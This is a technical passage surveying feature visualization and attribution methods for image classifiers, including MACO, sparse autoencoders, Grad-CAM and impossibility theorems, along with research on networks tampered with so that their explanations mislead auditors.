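A stronger way to prevent noise is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. *DEXTER* (2025) uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and adjusts the prompt until the image excites the chosen units. The results look realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator. If a unit responds to a watermark or an odd texture that the generator rarely produces, the search may return a realistic image of something else.

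Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) wanted to make natural-looking images without a generator. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, they reported that the standard procedure fails on large modern networks, however many transformations it uses. When they maximized a vision transformer's logits, the resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do.

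Their method, MACO, separates each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude r, which is the strength of a wave, and a phase φ, which is its position. It fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax E_τ[h(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here τ is a random crop with added noise. Fel and colleagues chose to adjust the phase because people recognize objects mainly by phase rather than magnitude. MACO needs no penalty weight λ, has half as many numbers to adjust and takes 256 steps.

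Fel and colleagues made 500 class images with MACO for each of three networks and compared them with images from the standard procedure. MACO's images were closer to real photographs of the class, as measured from the network's internal activations. For a vision transformer, the distance was 1,097 for MACO's images and 1,817 for the standard ones. Other classifiers also recognized MACO's images more often. For FlexiViT, another transformer, six other classifiers recognized between 64% and 96% of MACO's images and between 25% and 61% of the standard ones. These scores measure how much an image looks like its class, not whether it reveals what is peculiar to the network under study. An image that every classifier recognizes may reveal little about those peculiarities.

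Removing parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT shows what realism costs.

| Version | Distance from real images | Class logit |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 571.7 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |

The least natural images excite the class logit more than twice as much as the most natural ones, which people find easiest to read. Each method balances readability and strength of excitation differently.

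The transparency mask is a kind of attribution map. MACO averages the pixel gradients from all its steps, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and fades out the areas where the average is small. The mask shows only which parts of the synthetic image mattered during the search, so it does not identify the important parts of any photograph.

Fixing the magnitudes also prevents MACO from producing some images. For example, a picture of perfectly regular stripes concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, so MACO can't produce one, even for a unit that responds best to stripes. Fel and colleagues accept that showing a network's spurious features may require images with an unnatural spectrum, and that such images would score worse on their tests.

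*VITAL* (2025) goes further, aligning synthetic images with real ones by matching whole distributions of values, not just means and variances. Its images scored higher than MACO's in classification accuracy on the target network, and well above those of all other methods when evaluated with CLIP, a separate model of images and text. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that a dataset may lack the informative images, while an unconstrained search can find "fooling" ones. It proposes EnergyDPS to avoid both problems.

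### Directions instead of units

A single unit may be the wrong thing to visualize, because one unit can mix several ideas, as the unit for cats, foxes and cars does, and one idea may be spread over many units. The search can instead maximize h(x) = v·a(x), where a(x) is the vector of the layer's activations and v is any direction in that space. Random directions sometimes give interpretable pictures, but less often than single units do.

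Sparse autoencoders are a way to find better directions. *ADAPT* (2026), which applies them to language models, explains the idea behind them: a network may represent far more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, expands the 768 activations of an image patch into 8,192 features z and minimizes

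L = MSE(x̂, x) + λ mean(|z|)

Here x is the activation vector, not the image, and x̂ is its reconstruction. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features inactive.

The principle of feature visualization is the same for these features. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and maximizes one feature, while penalizing large pixel values and total variation and applying random transformations. MACO can also visualize concepts, which are directions that another method extracts from a network's activations. The two-pattern problem remains even with a cleaner direction, because the feature is still a nonlinear function of the pixels.

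Many researchers skip synthesis and look at the photographs that activate a feature most. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), one feature responded mainly to gulls and similar birds, and another to heads and throats across several classes. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) warn against reading a vision transformer feature's meaning from the patch where it is most active, because attention brings information to that patch from the whole image. They instead compute an attribution map with the feature's activation as the output to explain. This shows which parts of a particular photograph the feature depends on, which a synthetic image cannot show. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed the eyes and nose. In their tests, inserting the patches that the attribution map ranked highest restored the feature better than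 inserting the most active patches.

### Networks that need little regularization

Adversarial training largely removes the noise at its source. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss L on each image. Adversarial training first looks for the small change δ that increases the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image:

min_θ E[max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L_θ(x + δ, y)]

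Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training, then used gradient ascent with no regularizer to make images that maximized single units in the second-to-last layer. The images from ordinary networks were often meaningless or looked much like the starting image, while those from adversarially trained networks showed recognizable features. In the adversarially trained networks, the same unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that excited the unit most. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reported a similar improvement with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute.

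A result by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, helps to explain this. They divide the possible changes to an image into those that keep it realistic and those that take it away from the set of realistic images, the "manifold". For a small random change u, the score changes by about u·∇f. The average squared change is therefore proportional to ‖∇f‖² for all noise, and to ‖∇f_off‖² for the unrealistic part, which gives

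(effect of unrealistic noise) / (effect of all noise) = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

If unrealistic noise accounts for only 10% of the effect, only 10% of the gradient's squared length lies in unrealistic directions. Each step of gradient ascent then changes the image mostly in realistic ways. The equation is exact in the limit of very small noise. Experiments by Srinivas and colleagues support the hypothesis that adversarial training produces this kind of robustness.

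In robust networks, gradient maps and feature visualization produce similar images. A single gradient at a photograph contains recognizable structure, and the synthetic image results from many steps along similar gradients. The two still describe different inputs, and a robust unit, like any other, can have two preferred patterns. The images also explain the robust network, not the ordinary one it might replace.

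### Pictures that do not match the network's behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a unit's visualization could be unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. They built a unit A from a unit F that detects feathers, a unit D that detects doughnuts, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a visualization search:

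A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

If k is at least as large as D and F, the first term is zero for photographs, so A equals F and the unit detects feathers. During a visualization search, the second term is zero, so A equals D and the resulting image is a doughnut. For example, if D = 4, F = 7 and k = 10, A is 7 for a photograph and 4 for a synthetic image.

The trick works because synthetic images are easy to recognize at every stage of the search. E was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues rearranged the visualizations of the entire last layer of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) in this way, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

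The second construction relies on synthetic images usually exciting units far more than any photograph does. It adds components that stay inactive below that level, so it needs no classifier. With these components, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly the same visualization, and accuracy did not change. Adversarial training offered little protection. In a robust ResNet-50, natural and synthetic images produced more similar activations, but achieving the same result lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

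Geirhos and colleagues cite two groups that have since reached similar outcomes by different means. Bareeva and colleagues (2024) altered visualizations by fine-tuning the network, and Nanfack and colleagues (2024) changed which photographs excite a unit most while leaving its visualization alone. An outside auditor who receives a network from its developer therefore can't rely on either the visualizations or the photographs alone. These experiments are less worrying for researchers who trained the network themselves, since nobody has tampered with it.

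Geirhos and colleagues compared how an untampered network, Inception-V1, processes synthetic images and photographs. For ten classes, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that the two kinds of image produced in each layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A good visualization of "cat" should score well above 0 in any layer where the network represents parts of cats.

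Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that in these layers a synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The images' unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because photographs from two other datasets, one of them made up of classes outside ImageNet, resembled other photographs of their own class much more than the visualizations did.

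Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, since it covers only one network, one visualization method and the units of the last layer. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so an image with the right parts in unusual places may score poorly even if it excites the right channels. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a class visualization is a typical member of its class.

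### What the best image allows us to conclude

Geirhos and colleagues also prove how little we can generally infer about a unit from the images that excite it most and least. Let f be the unit's response, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose we know which images give the lowest and highest responses, and what those responses are. If we guess the midpoint of these two responses for any other image, our error is at most half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that f is a neural network.

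Two functions of a single pixel show why:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)
f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

The functions f₁ and f₂ can both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are tiny ReLU networks, so the problem isn't limited to functions that training could never produce.

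| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its response? | Can we tell whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| Piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| A limit on how fast it changes | No | Only if the limit is low |
| Linear plus a constant, several inputs | No | No |
| Linear plus a constant, one input | Yes | Yes |
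| Constant | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is consistent with the earlier result that the best image for a linear unit reveals its weights, because the two cases place different limits on the image. If each pixel can vary only between 0 and 1, the best image sets every pixel to one of those values, which reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. A limit on the norm instead makes the best image proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit, or a regularizer, can make linear units predictable. It doesn't make nonlinear units predictable. In the two-pattern example, changing w₂ from (0, 2) to (0, 1) leaves the best image and its activation unchanged but halves the response to the photograph.

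The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so people could still guess correctly about many of the units that training produces, as they have in some experiments. Researchers do not yet know whether ordinary training tends to produce predictable units.

### Exploratory use

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always together with other methods such as natural examples. Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass the comparison of processing paths by definition, since the network processes them as photographs. But the theorem extends to them, because two units can share their top ten photographs and respond differently to everything else. Photographs also can't show which of several features that occur together excites the unit. If every photograph that excites a unit contains both a dog and a lawn, a synthetic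 image of fur without grass is useful evidence of which one matters.

*Feature Visualization* includes a unit that shows how synthetic images and photographs can be used together. A single synthetic image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. In a more diverse set of synthetic images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead. The photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

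## What theory proves about gradients, and why it stops short of the other methods

Simonyan and colleagues' gradient map is based on a linear approximation of the class score near one photograph. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that seven other attribution methods also use such an approximation, including three that remove pixels instead of differentiating. Their theory explicitly excludes Grad-CAM. It does not mention Mask or feature visualization, so we have to use the definitions to determine whether it could apply to them.

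### One definition for eight methods

Let f be the classifier's output for one class, x₀ the photograph and G a set of simple functions, usually linear ones. Random noise ξ from a distribution Z turns x₀ into altered images x_ξ, by addition or by multiplication. These altered images make up the neighbourhood. Local function approximation picks the simple function that fits f best on average over the neighbourhood:

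g* = argmin_{g ∈ G} E_{ξ∼Z} ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. Han and colleagues accept only losses whose average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered image. The explanation consists of the weights w of the best linear function. For continuous noise, they use a gradient-matching loss, which compares slopes instead of outputs:

ℓ = ‖∇_ξ f(x_ξ) − ∇_ξ g(x_ξ)‖²

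Two functions with the same slopes everywhere can differ only by a constant, so this loss determines the weights but not the bias.

SmoothGrad follows in one step. With x_ξ = x₀ + ξ and a linear g, the slope of g is always w, so the task is to minimize E‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖². The vector with the smallest average squared distance from a set of vectors is their mean, which gives

w = E[∇f(x₀ + ξ)]

The best linear fit is the SmoothGrad map, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Its remaining loss is the variance of the gradients, summed over the pixels. VarGrad maps this variance, so it shows how badly SmoothGrad's linear function fits at each pixel. A method can satisfy the definition and still describe the classifier poorly, because even the best linear fit to a strongly curved function may be bad.

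For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, the noise fades the whole image by a factor α between 0 and 1. Let each pixel have its own mask value m_i, and let g(m) = w·m be a linear function of the mask. The chain rule gives the slope of f(m ⊙ x₀) with respect to m_i as x_i ∂f/∂x_i. Setting every mask value to α and again taking the mean gives

w_i = x_i ∫₀¹ ∂f(αx₀)/∂x_i dα

All the pixels must fade by the same factor α. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), fading them together gives each pixel 1/3, for a total of 1, which equals the score. Fading each pixel by its own random factor would give each 1/4, for a total of only 3/4. If α stays close to 1, the result is gradient times input.

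| Method | Altered images | Noise | What the fit compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ + ξ | Gaussian | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ + ξ | Gaussian | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | x₀ + ξ | Gaussian, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | αx₀ | α uniform from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | αx₀ | α uniform close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | x₀ ⊙ ξ | Random on/off masks, mostly near the original | Outputs |
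| KernelSHAP | x₀ ⊙ ξ | Random on/off masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x₀ ⊙ (1 − ξ) | One pixel or region off at a time | Drop in output |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear function to the classifier's outputs. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the pixels instead of hiding superpixels.

The theory can cover methods that delete parts of an image, as the last three rows show. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP qualify because each returns one weight per pixel or region, and those weights form the linear model that best predicts the output over a specified set of altered images.

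The theory does not even cover all gradient methods. Han and colleagues exclude maps that discard the sign, because a loss that ignores signs can be zero when f and g differ. The theory therefore covers the signed gradient but not SmoothGrad-Squared or the map of gradient magnitudes that Simonyan and colleagues displayed. It also excludes DeepLIFT, LRP, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, because their backward passes do not compute true gradients.

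### What counts as recovering the classifier

As a sanity check, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear classifier should recover that classifier. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights w and pass. The other five methods return w_i x_i and fail, although a small change to their losses would remove the extra factor x_i. For continuous inputs such as pixel values, they therefore recommend using methods that add noise to the input, or modifying those that multiply the input by noise.

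Fong and Vedaldi, by contrast, objected to the gradient because it returns w for every image. The disagreement is about what an explanation is for. The weights predict the effect of changing a pixel, while the products describe what each pixel contributed to this image's score. The sanity check assumes that the first is the goal, so it can't show which map is better for someone who wants the second.

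On/off masks have another weakness with continuous inputs. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, the output is 0 whether the pixel is on or off, so removing the pixel gives it no importance, even though the slope there is −π. Han and colleagues conclude that discrete noise cannot recover functions that vary this quickly.

### When adding noise and taking gradients agree

SmoothGrad averages slopes, while C-LIME never computes a slope and only fits a line to outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, had already proved that the two give the same answer if they use the same Gaussian noise and enough samples:

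SmoothGrad = C-LIME = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where a ~ N(x₀, Σ)

For a single input, the proof starts from the slope of a fitted line, which is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, cov(a, f(a))/σ². For Gaussian noise, integration by parts (Stein's lemma) gives cov(a, f(a)) = σ² E[f′(a)], so the fitted slope equals the average slope, E[f′(a)]. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with σ = 1, the average slope and the slope of a line fitted to the outputs of many noisy copies are both about 0.16.

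Agarwal and colleagues also prove that both maps are stable. If no gradient of f is longer than B, moving the image by a distance r changes the map by at most rB/(2σ). Doubling the noise σ halves this limit, regardless of the number of pixels. But more noise also makes the map describe a larger neighbourhood, so a more stable map does not necessarily describe the classifier better at the original photograph.

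The equivalence between SmoothGrad and C-LIME holds for averages over unlimited samples, but the two methods differ greatly at practical sample sizes. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with ln d for SmoothGrad and with d ln d for C-LIME, where d is the number of inputs. For a colour image with 150,528 input values, C-LIME would have to fit 150,528 weights, which a few thousand noisy copies could not determine. SmoothGrad gives a usable map with 50 noisy copies. Ordinary LIME avoids the problem by fitting weights for about 50 superpixels, but the theorem does not cover superpixels.

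### No free lunch

No explanation that is simpler than the classifier can be accurate everywhere. Han and colleagues make this precise with the distance between f and the set of simple functions, which is the worst error of the best simple function over all inputs:

d(f, G) = min_{g ∈ G} max_x ℓ(f, g at x)

If an explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, however small ε is, the theorem guarantees that its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). The proof uses the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* has its largest error as the new neighbourhood. The largest error on this line is the largest error of g* anywhere, which can't be smaller than that of the best function in G.

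In the saturation example, the straight line that best matches f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) on inputs from 0 to 2 is x/2 + 1/4, which is wrong by up to 1/4. The gradient at x = 2 gives the constant function 1, which is right from 1 to 2 but wrong by 1 at x = 0, well above the guaranteed minimum error of 1/4.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may lead to an image that no camera would produce, and the theorem doesn't limit how accurate an explanation can be on realistic images. It also doesn't rank the methods. In practice, it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation until someone specifies which changes to the image matter.

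Han and colleagues illustrated this with neural networks that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country, or loan repayment from 24 features of an applicant. They altered the features that each explanation method ranked as least important and measured the change in the prediction. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. None of these experiments used images, so they don't show how much the choice of test matters for photographs.

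### A framework that does include Mask

*Explaining by Removing* classifies 26 methods by how they remove features, which output they explain, and how they summarize the results. All six methods below explain the prediction for a single image.

| Method | Removal | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Drop in score when one region is missing |
| RISE | Zeros | Average score when the region is visible |
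| LIME | A default colour | Weights of a fitted linear function |
| Mask | Blur | Small set whose removal gives a low score |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur | Set of fixed size that gives the highest score alone |
| FIDO | Generated content | Small set that gives a high score alone |

The framework treats Mask's deletion game as a search for a set of pixels, which makes Mask a feature selection method. Occlusion, RISE and LIME are feature attribution methods, which return a number for every feature. An exact search might have to try every possible set of pixels, so Mask uses gradient descent to optimize a mask with values between 0 and 1.

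Mask fits the framework imperfectly because the blurred image still depends on the pixels that the blur is meant to remove. A mountain, for example, remains visible as a large shape. *Explaining by Removing* argues that the only kind of removal consistent with the rules of probability is averaging the prediction over everything that could plausibly replace the removed pixels. This kind of removal gives all the methods an interpretation in terms of information, but blurring is not guaranteed to do so.

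The framework can reveal small differences between methods. RISE is close to the Banzhaf value, a measure from voting theory. A feature's Banzhaf value is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it, while RISE uses only the first average. In the earlier example f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with a third pixel that has no effect, RISE gave the pixels 1, 1 and 3/4. The Banzhaf values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the subtraction correctly gives the irrelevant pixel a score of zero.

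But a method can belong to the framework without being faithful. The classification shows that Mask and occlusion are related ways of testing a classifier on the same altered images, though it doesn't show that theorems about linear weights that hold for one also hold for the other.

### Why Mask is not a linear approximation

Mask does not recover the pixels' contributions to the score, even when the classifier is linear. Suppose three pixels contribute 3, 0.5 and −1, and the deletion game adds a penalty of λ = 1 for each deleted pixel. Deleting a pixel is worthwhile only if its contribution exceeds 1, so Mask deletes the first pixel and keeps the other two. If the first contribution rises to 30, the mask stays the same, whereas Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the other methods that multiply would assign that pixel 3 in the first case and 30 in the second.

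Mask has one exact connection to gradients. If deletion sets pixels to zero, the slope of the simple deletion objective at the full mask is x_i ∂f/∂x_i − λ, whose first term is gradient times input. One step of gradient descent from the intact image would lower the mask exactly where gradient times input exceeds λ. From the second step on, the search uses slopes at partly deleted images, and the gradient at the intact image may contain no information about those slopes. Fong and Vedaldi present this as an advantage because the search draws on many gradient evaluations instead of one.

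Even this connection does not hold under Mask's standard settings, because the search starts from a circular mask instead of the intact image. The first term also depends on what fills the masked area. It is (x_i − μ₀) ∂f/∂x_i for a constant colour μ₀, but zero for a blur whose width grows from zero, because a very narrow blur changes the image in proportion to the square of its width.

These reasons follow from the definitions, not from a published theorem about Mask. They also explain why the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply directly to Mask. The theorem concerns a function g that predicts the output for every altered image, while Mask supplies a single deletion and its effect. If a user turned that result into a general rule, such as "the score is low whenever this region is missing", the theorem would apply to the rule, because g can have any form.

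### Why Grad-CAM is not one either

HiResCAM, which leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging, is gradient times input applied to feature maps. The result for gradient times input therefore also applies to HiResCAM if we treat the head (f_explain) as the whole classifier. The neighbourhood then consists of slightly faded feature maps, which may not correspond to any photograph.

Grad-CAM's channel weights α_k also fit the definition, because they are proportional to the weights of a local linear approximation to the head, restricted to uniform shifts of whole channels. The theory does not cover Grad-CAM's next step, which multiplies each α_k by its feature map and treats the result as the importance of separate cells. As shown earlier, a head that subtracts one cell from another can produce a blank Grad-CAM map. So Grad-CAM cannot recover even a linear head unless the head gives every cell in a channel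 the same weight, as it does after global average pooling. The final ReLU also discards the negative part of the map.

A more basic argument applies even after global average pooling. Any local function approximation depends only on f, the neighbourhood and the loss, so two networks that compute the same function of the pixels must get the same explanation. A ResNet with an added layer that flips the last feature maps from left to right still gives every image the same scores, because pooling uses only the mean of each map. Its pixel gradients don't change either, but its Grad-CAM map is mirrored, which puts the highlight on the wrong side of the photograph. Grad-CAM also assumes that cells in the feature map still correspond to places in the image. Convolutional layers make this plausible, but f does not guarantee it.

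These arguments also follow from the definitions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues published a theorem about Grad-CAM applied to a network that cannot use part of the image.

### The published reason for excluding Grad-CAM

Han and colleagues give a different reason, classing Grad-CAM as "model-independent" based on an argument in Srinivas and Fleuret's *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). As the discussion of CAM showed, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. That amount can be any function q(x) of the image, and adding it changes each logit's gradient by ∇q. Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits S₁ = 3x₁ and S₂ = x₁, so the second pixel, x₂, has no effect. Adding 10x₂ to both logits keeps the probabilities the same for every image but changes the gradient of S₁ from (3, 0) to (3, 10), which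 makes the irrelevant pixel look like the most important one.

Srinivas and Fleuret direct this argument at logit gradients in general, so it counts equally against the plain gradient of a logit. The work they list as affected includes Simonyan and colleagues' original map, SmoothGrad and extremal perturbations as well as Grad-CAM. Whether a method is vulnerable depends on the output it explains.

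| Method | Usual output | Can the shift change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Logit | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Logit | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Logit | Yes |
| Extremal perturbations | Logit | Yes |
| Class visualization | Logit | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Probability | No |
| Mask | Probability | No |

If an explanation must be faithful to the probabilities, the shift rules out every method that uses a single logit, including two of the eight that Han and colleagues accept. If it only has to be faithful to the logit, the shift is no objection, because adding q changes the logit. Either way, the argument doesn't separate Grad-CAM from the plain gradient. Its averaging and dependence on an inner layer are better reasons for leaving Grad-CAM out.

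Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the shift on Grad-CAM. They took a VGG-19 and added to every logit ten times the total activation in the top left cell of the last pooling layer. The probabilities did not change, but the Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top left corner, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed where they were. Training would not remove the added term, because the term does not affect the loss. Anyone uploading a network to a public repository could add such a term, and users who checked only the predictions would not notice.

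Standard Grad-CAM should not produce the sharp corner in these maps. It averages the gradient over each channel, so the extra gradient raises every α_k by the same amount, 10/Z, and should add a multiple of the total activation across the whole map. Multiplying cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, would produce the corner, so the experiment may have used a variant of Grad-CAM. The shift would still distort the standard version.

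Explaining the probability, or the difference between two logits, removes q from the calculation but doesn't make gradients trustworthy in general. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the gradient of the loss is as vulnerable to a tiny, rapid sine wave as the gradient of a class score. For a confident prediction, the true gradient of the loss is close to zero, so a small disturbance can easily dominate it.

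Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often show recognizable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, with exp(S_c(x)) proportional to the probability density of image x in class c. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained one of them to also match the density of the real images more closely. Its accuracy was 72.20%, compared with 78.01% for the ordinary network, but its gradients were clearer. Its gradient maps were also better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying which pixels were unimportant to the ordinary network. A gradient map may therefore partly show what typical images look like rather than what distinguishes one class from another.

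### Grad-CAM and Shapley values

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, tries to supply the theory that Grad-CAM lacks. Cai treats each cell of the feature map as a player in a cooperative game, where the payoff U is the class score when only some of the cells are active. Computing each cell's Shapley value exactly would take far too many runs of the network's head, so Cai replaces U with its first-order Taylor expansion around the full feature map.

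With this expansion, adding cell j always changes the score by Σ_k Aᵏ_j ∂U/∂Aᵏ_j, whichever cells are already present. The average over all orders is therefore the same amount, which is the HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM replaces the gradient with its mean over the channel, so its value can differ from this average. Cai defends the averaging by arguing that gradients are often noisy, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. With global average pooling, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give the Shapley values of the expanded game.

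This proof depends little on the choice of the Shapley value, because once a cell's contribution is constant, occlusion and the Banzhaf value would give the same number. All the difficulty is in the expansion, which uses slopes at the full feature map to predict the effect of switching cells off completely. Two small heads, each with two cells active at 1, show how this prediction can fail.

| Head | HiResCAM | Exact Shapley values |
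|---|---|---|
| min(A₁ + A₂, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| A₁A₂ | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Both heads have a score of 1, but the HiResCAM values add up to 0 for one and 2 for the other. Cai therefore proposes ShapleyCAM, which adds second derivatives. This corrects the product, since a second-order expansion of A₁A₂ is exact. It doesn't help with the minimum, whose second derivatives are zero on either side of the kink. The logits of a head made of linear layers and ReLUs also have zero second derivatives away from their kinks, so the correction can matter only if the payoff includes something smoother, such as the softmax. Cai found that second derivatives usually improved the maps in tests on 12 networks. The theorem, however, justifies HiResCAM more than Grad-CAM.

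### Feature visualization has no photograph to approximate

Local function approximation starts from an image x₀, so feature visualization, which has no such image, falls outside the definition. The result of feature visualization depends on the unit, the regularizer and the search, and is the same whichever photograph the user wants to explain.

Treating the finished image x* as x₀ would not help. If x* is a maximum inside the allowed range of pixel values and the search uses no regularizer, a smooth unit's gradient is zero there. The best linear approximation near x* is then a constant, and the gradient map is blank. If the search fixes the norm of the image, the gradient at x* points in the same direction as x* itself, as in the earlier example of a unit with two preferred patterns, so the approximation only repeats the synthetic image. Han and colleagues do not discuss feature visualization,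 but these points follow from the definitions.

Srinivas and Fleuret offer a different theory for class visualizations. If exp(S_c(x)) is proportional to a density, maximizing the logit finds the most probable image of the class under the network's implicit model, and regularizers move the search towards natural images. A class visualization would then show what is typical of the class under that model, but might show little about how the network tells classes apart. The theory applies to class logits but not to units in inner layers. For those units, the available result is a theorem by Geirhos and colleagues, which shows how little the images that activate a unit most and least reveal about its other responses.

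### Limits that apply to the covered methods too

A theory of gradients gives the methods it covers a modest advantage. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees only one feature's attribution and has to decide, for example, whether raising that feature would raise the score. It proves that for any complete and linear method, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing. Linear here means that if a classifier adds up separate functions of each feature, the method treats each feature separately. The result requires the class of models to include simple piecewise linear functions, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

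A single pixel at x = 1, with a baseline of 0, shows the reason. Let f₁(x) = x, and let f₂(x) be 4x up to x = 1/2 and 3 − 2x after that, so that it climbs to 2 and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both functions, even though f₁ is rising near x = 1 and f₂ is falling there. The attribution includes the function's behavior far away, near the baseline, and so loses the local information that the user wanted.

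The plain gradient distinguishes f₁ from f₂. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the changes to the feature are small enough. This reverses the usual ranking, which favours Integrated Gradients for the axioms it satisfies. But when they changed single pixels in images by up to 10% of their range, the plain gradient did about as well as guessing, and so did SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Single pixels are a severe test, since few people read a heatmap pixel by pixel.

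The theorem does not extend to Mask or Grad-CAM because neither is complete, meaning that the pixel values in their maps do not have to add up to a difference in the class score. This is not evidence that they would do better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then running the model repeatedly on inputs with the relevant changes. Mask comes close to this when the question is whether blurring a region lowers the score, but its result does not extend to other changes.

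Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, essentially because equally good models can rely on different features.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Whether it does depends on what the user already knows about the function f. If the user knows only that f is differentiable, the gradient at x₀ is uninformative, because we can change f in a tiny region around x₀ to produce any gradient there without changing the value of f at any of the sampled inputs. The gradient remains uninformative if the user also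 knows a limit on the size of the gradient.

The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. If moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr, the linear approximation is wrong by at most βr²/2. With β = 2, the error at a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.01. An ordinary ReLU network has no such β, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Günther and colleagues connect this to the clearer gradients of adversarially trained networks, but their theorems concern tabular data, and they leave images to future work.

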